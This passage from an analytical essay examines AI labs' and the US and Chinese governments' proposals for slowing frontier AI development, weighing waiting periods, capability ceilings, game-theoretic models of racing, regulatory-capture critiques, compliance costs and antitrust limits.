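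Amodei's waiting periods are more revealing. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. He proposed that the law require an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days before companies use much stronger models this way. He was therefore willing to accept a delay four to six times as long if it applied to his rivals too. Someone with assurance-game preferences would propose this, although he risks little by asking for a law if Congress is unlikely to pass it.

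Altman and Brockman replied the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to prove its safeguards worked before moving up to the next level. They said OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than build it if that meant losing human control. But UA.News noted that they didn't say what the government's role should be or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that labs calculate this differently.

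Jensen Huang openly disagreed with both companies about the need to slow down. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips for new models, so he could lose from a slowdown even if he didn't care which lab won. He might also disagree because he thinks the danger is small.

### The American and Chinese governments

The agreements between Trump and Xi show less about what either government would give up. A channel for reporting AI incidents is useful both to a state that wants to slow down and to one that wants to win without starting a war by accident. From what has been made public, neither the November guardrails nor the agreement on military decisions limits how fast either country may build superintelligence.

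The agreements may still help if each side mainly doubts the other's intentions. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equally capable states will each keep a pause as long as the other does, provided both fear losing control enough. Regular talks could make it easier for each to believe that the other will keep the pause. Talks would do little to restrain a state that prefers to race whatever its rival does. Neither government has yet had to accept a limit on speed that the other could check, so nobody can tell from the dialogue which kind of state either one is.

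### Does slowing down protect the leaders?

Critics of a coordinated slowdown say it would mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October 2026. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise how far the bill would override state laws, according to a Semafor report cited by UA.News. By the end of November, Amodei wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

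The companies do have a financial motive. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would help the labs because each new model costs far more than the last, and investors can more easily see how a lab will make money if it isn't spending billions on an endless race. In Gan's model, however, the labs gain from a common rule mainly because it makes a catastrophe less likely, which would also benefit everyone else. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge against Anthropic, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, and lose influence when an issue becomes politically important.

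If every lab has to slow down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, but under a ceiling that no lab may pass until safety improves, the others can catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, for example, a firm that is behind develops at full speed while the leader waits. A leader who wants above all to be first should therefore support the equal slowdown and oppose the ceiling.

Altman and Brockman proposed a ceiling. Amodei said Congress could either limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI or bar them from training and deploying models above a given level without suitable safeguards. He preferred the second option. These positions are some evidence against the view that the companies only want to preserve their lead, but the evidence is weaker because the first company to prove its safeguards could move ahead again before its rivals.

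Smaller developers have a separate worry, which is the cost of compliance. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies whose models are the most powerful or close to it, but he left the threshold to the regulator. If the threshold is too low, start-ups and developers of freely available models would have to pay for audits that only a large company can easily afford. If it is too high, a reckless newcomer could get close to the frontier before anyone inspects its work.

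The companies may not be able to avoid these problems with a private deal, because competition law might treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.
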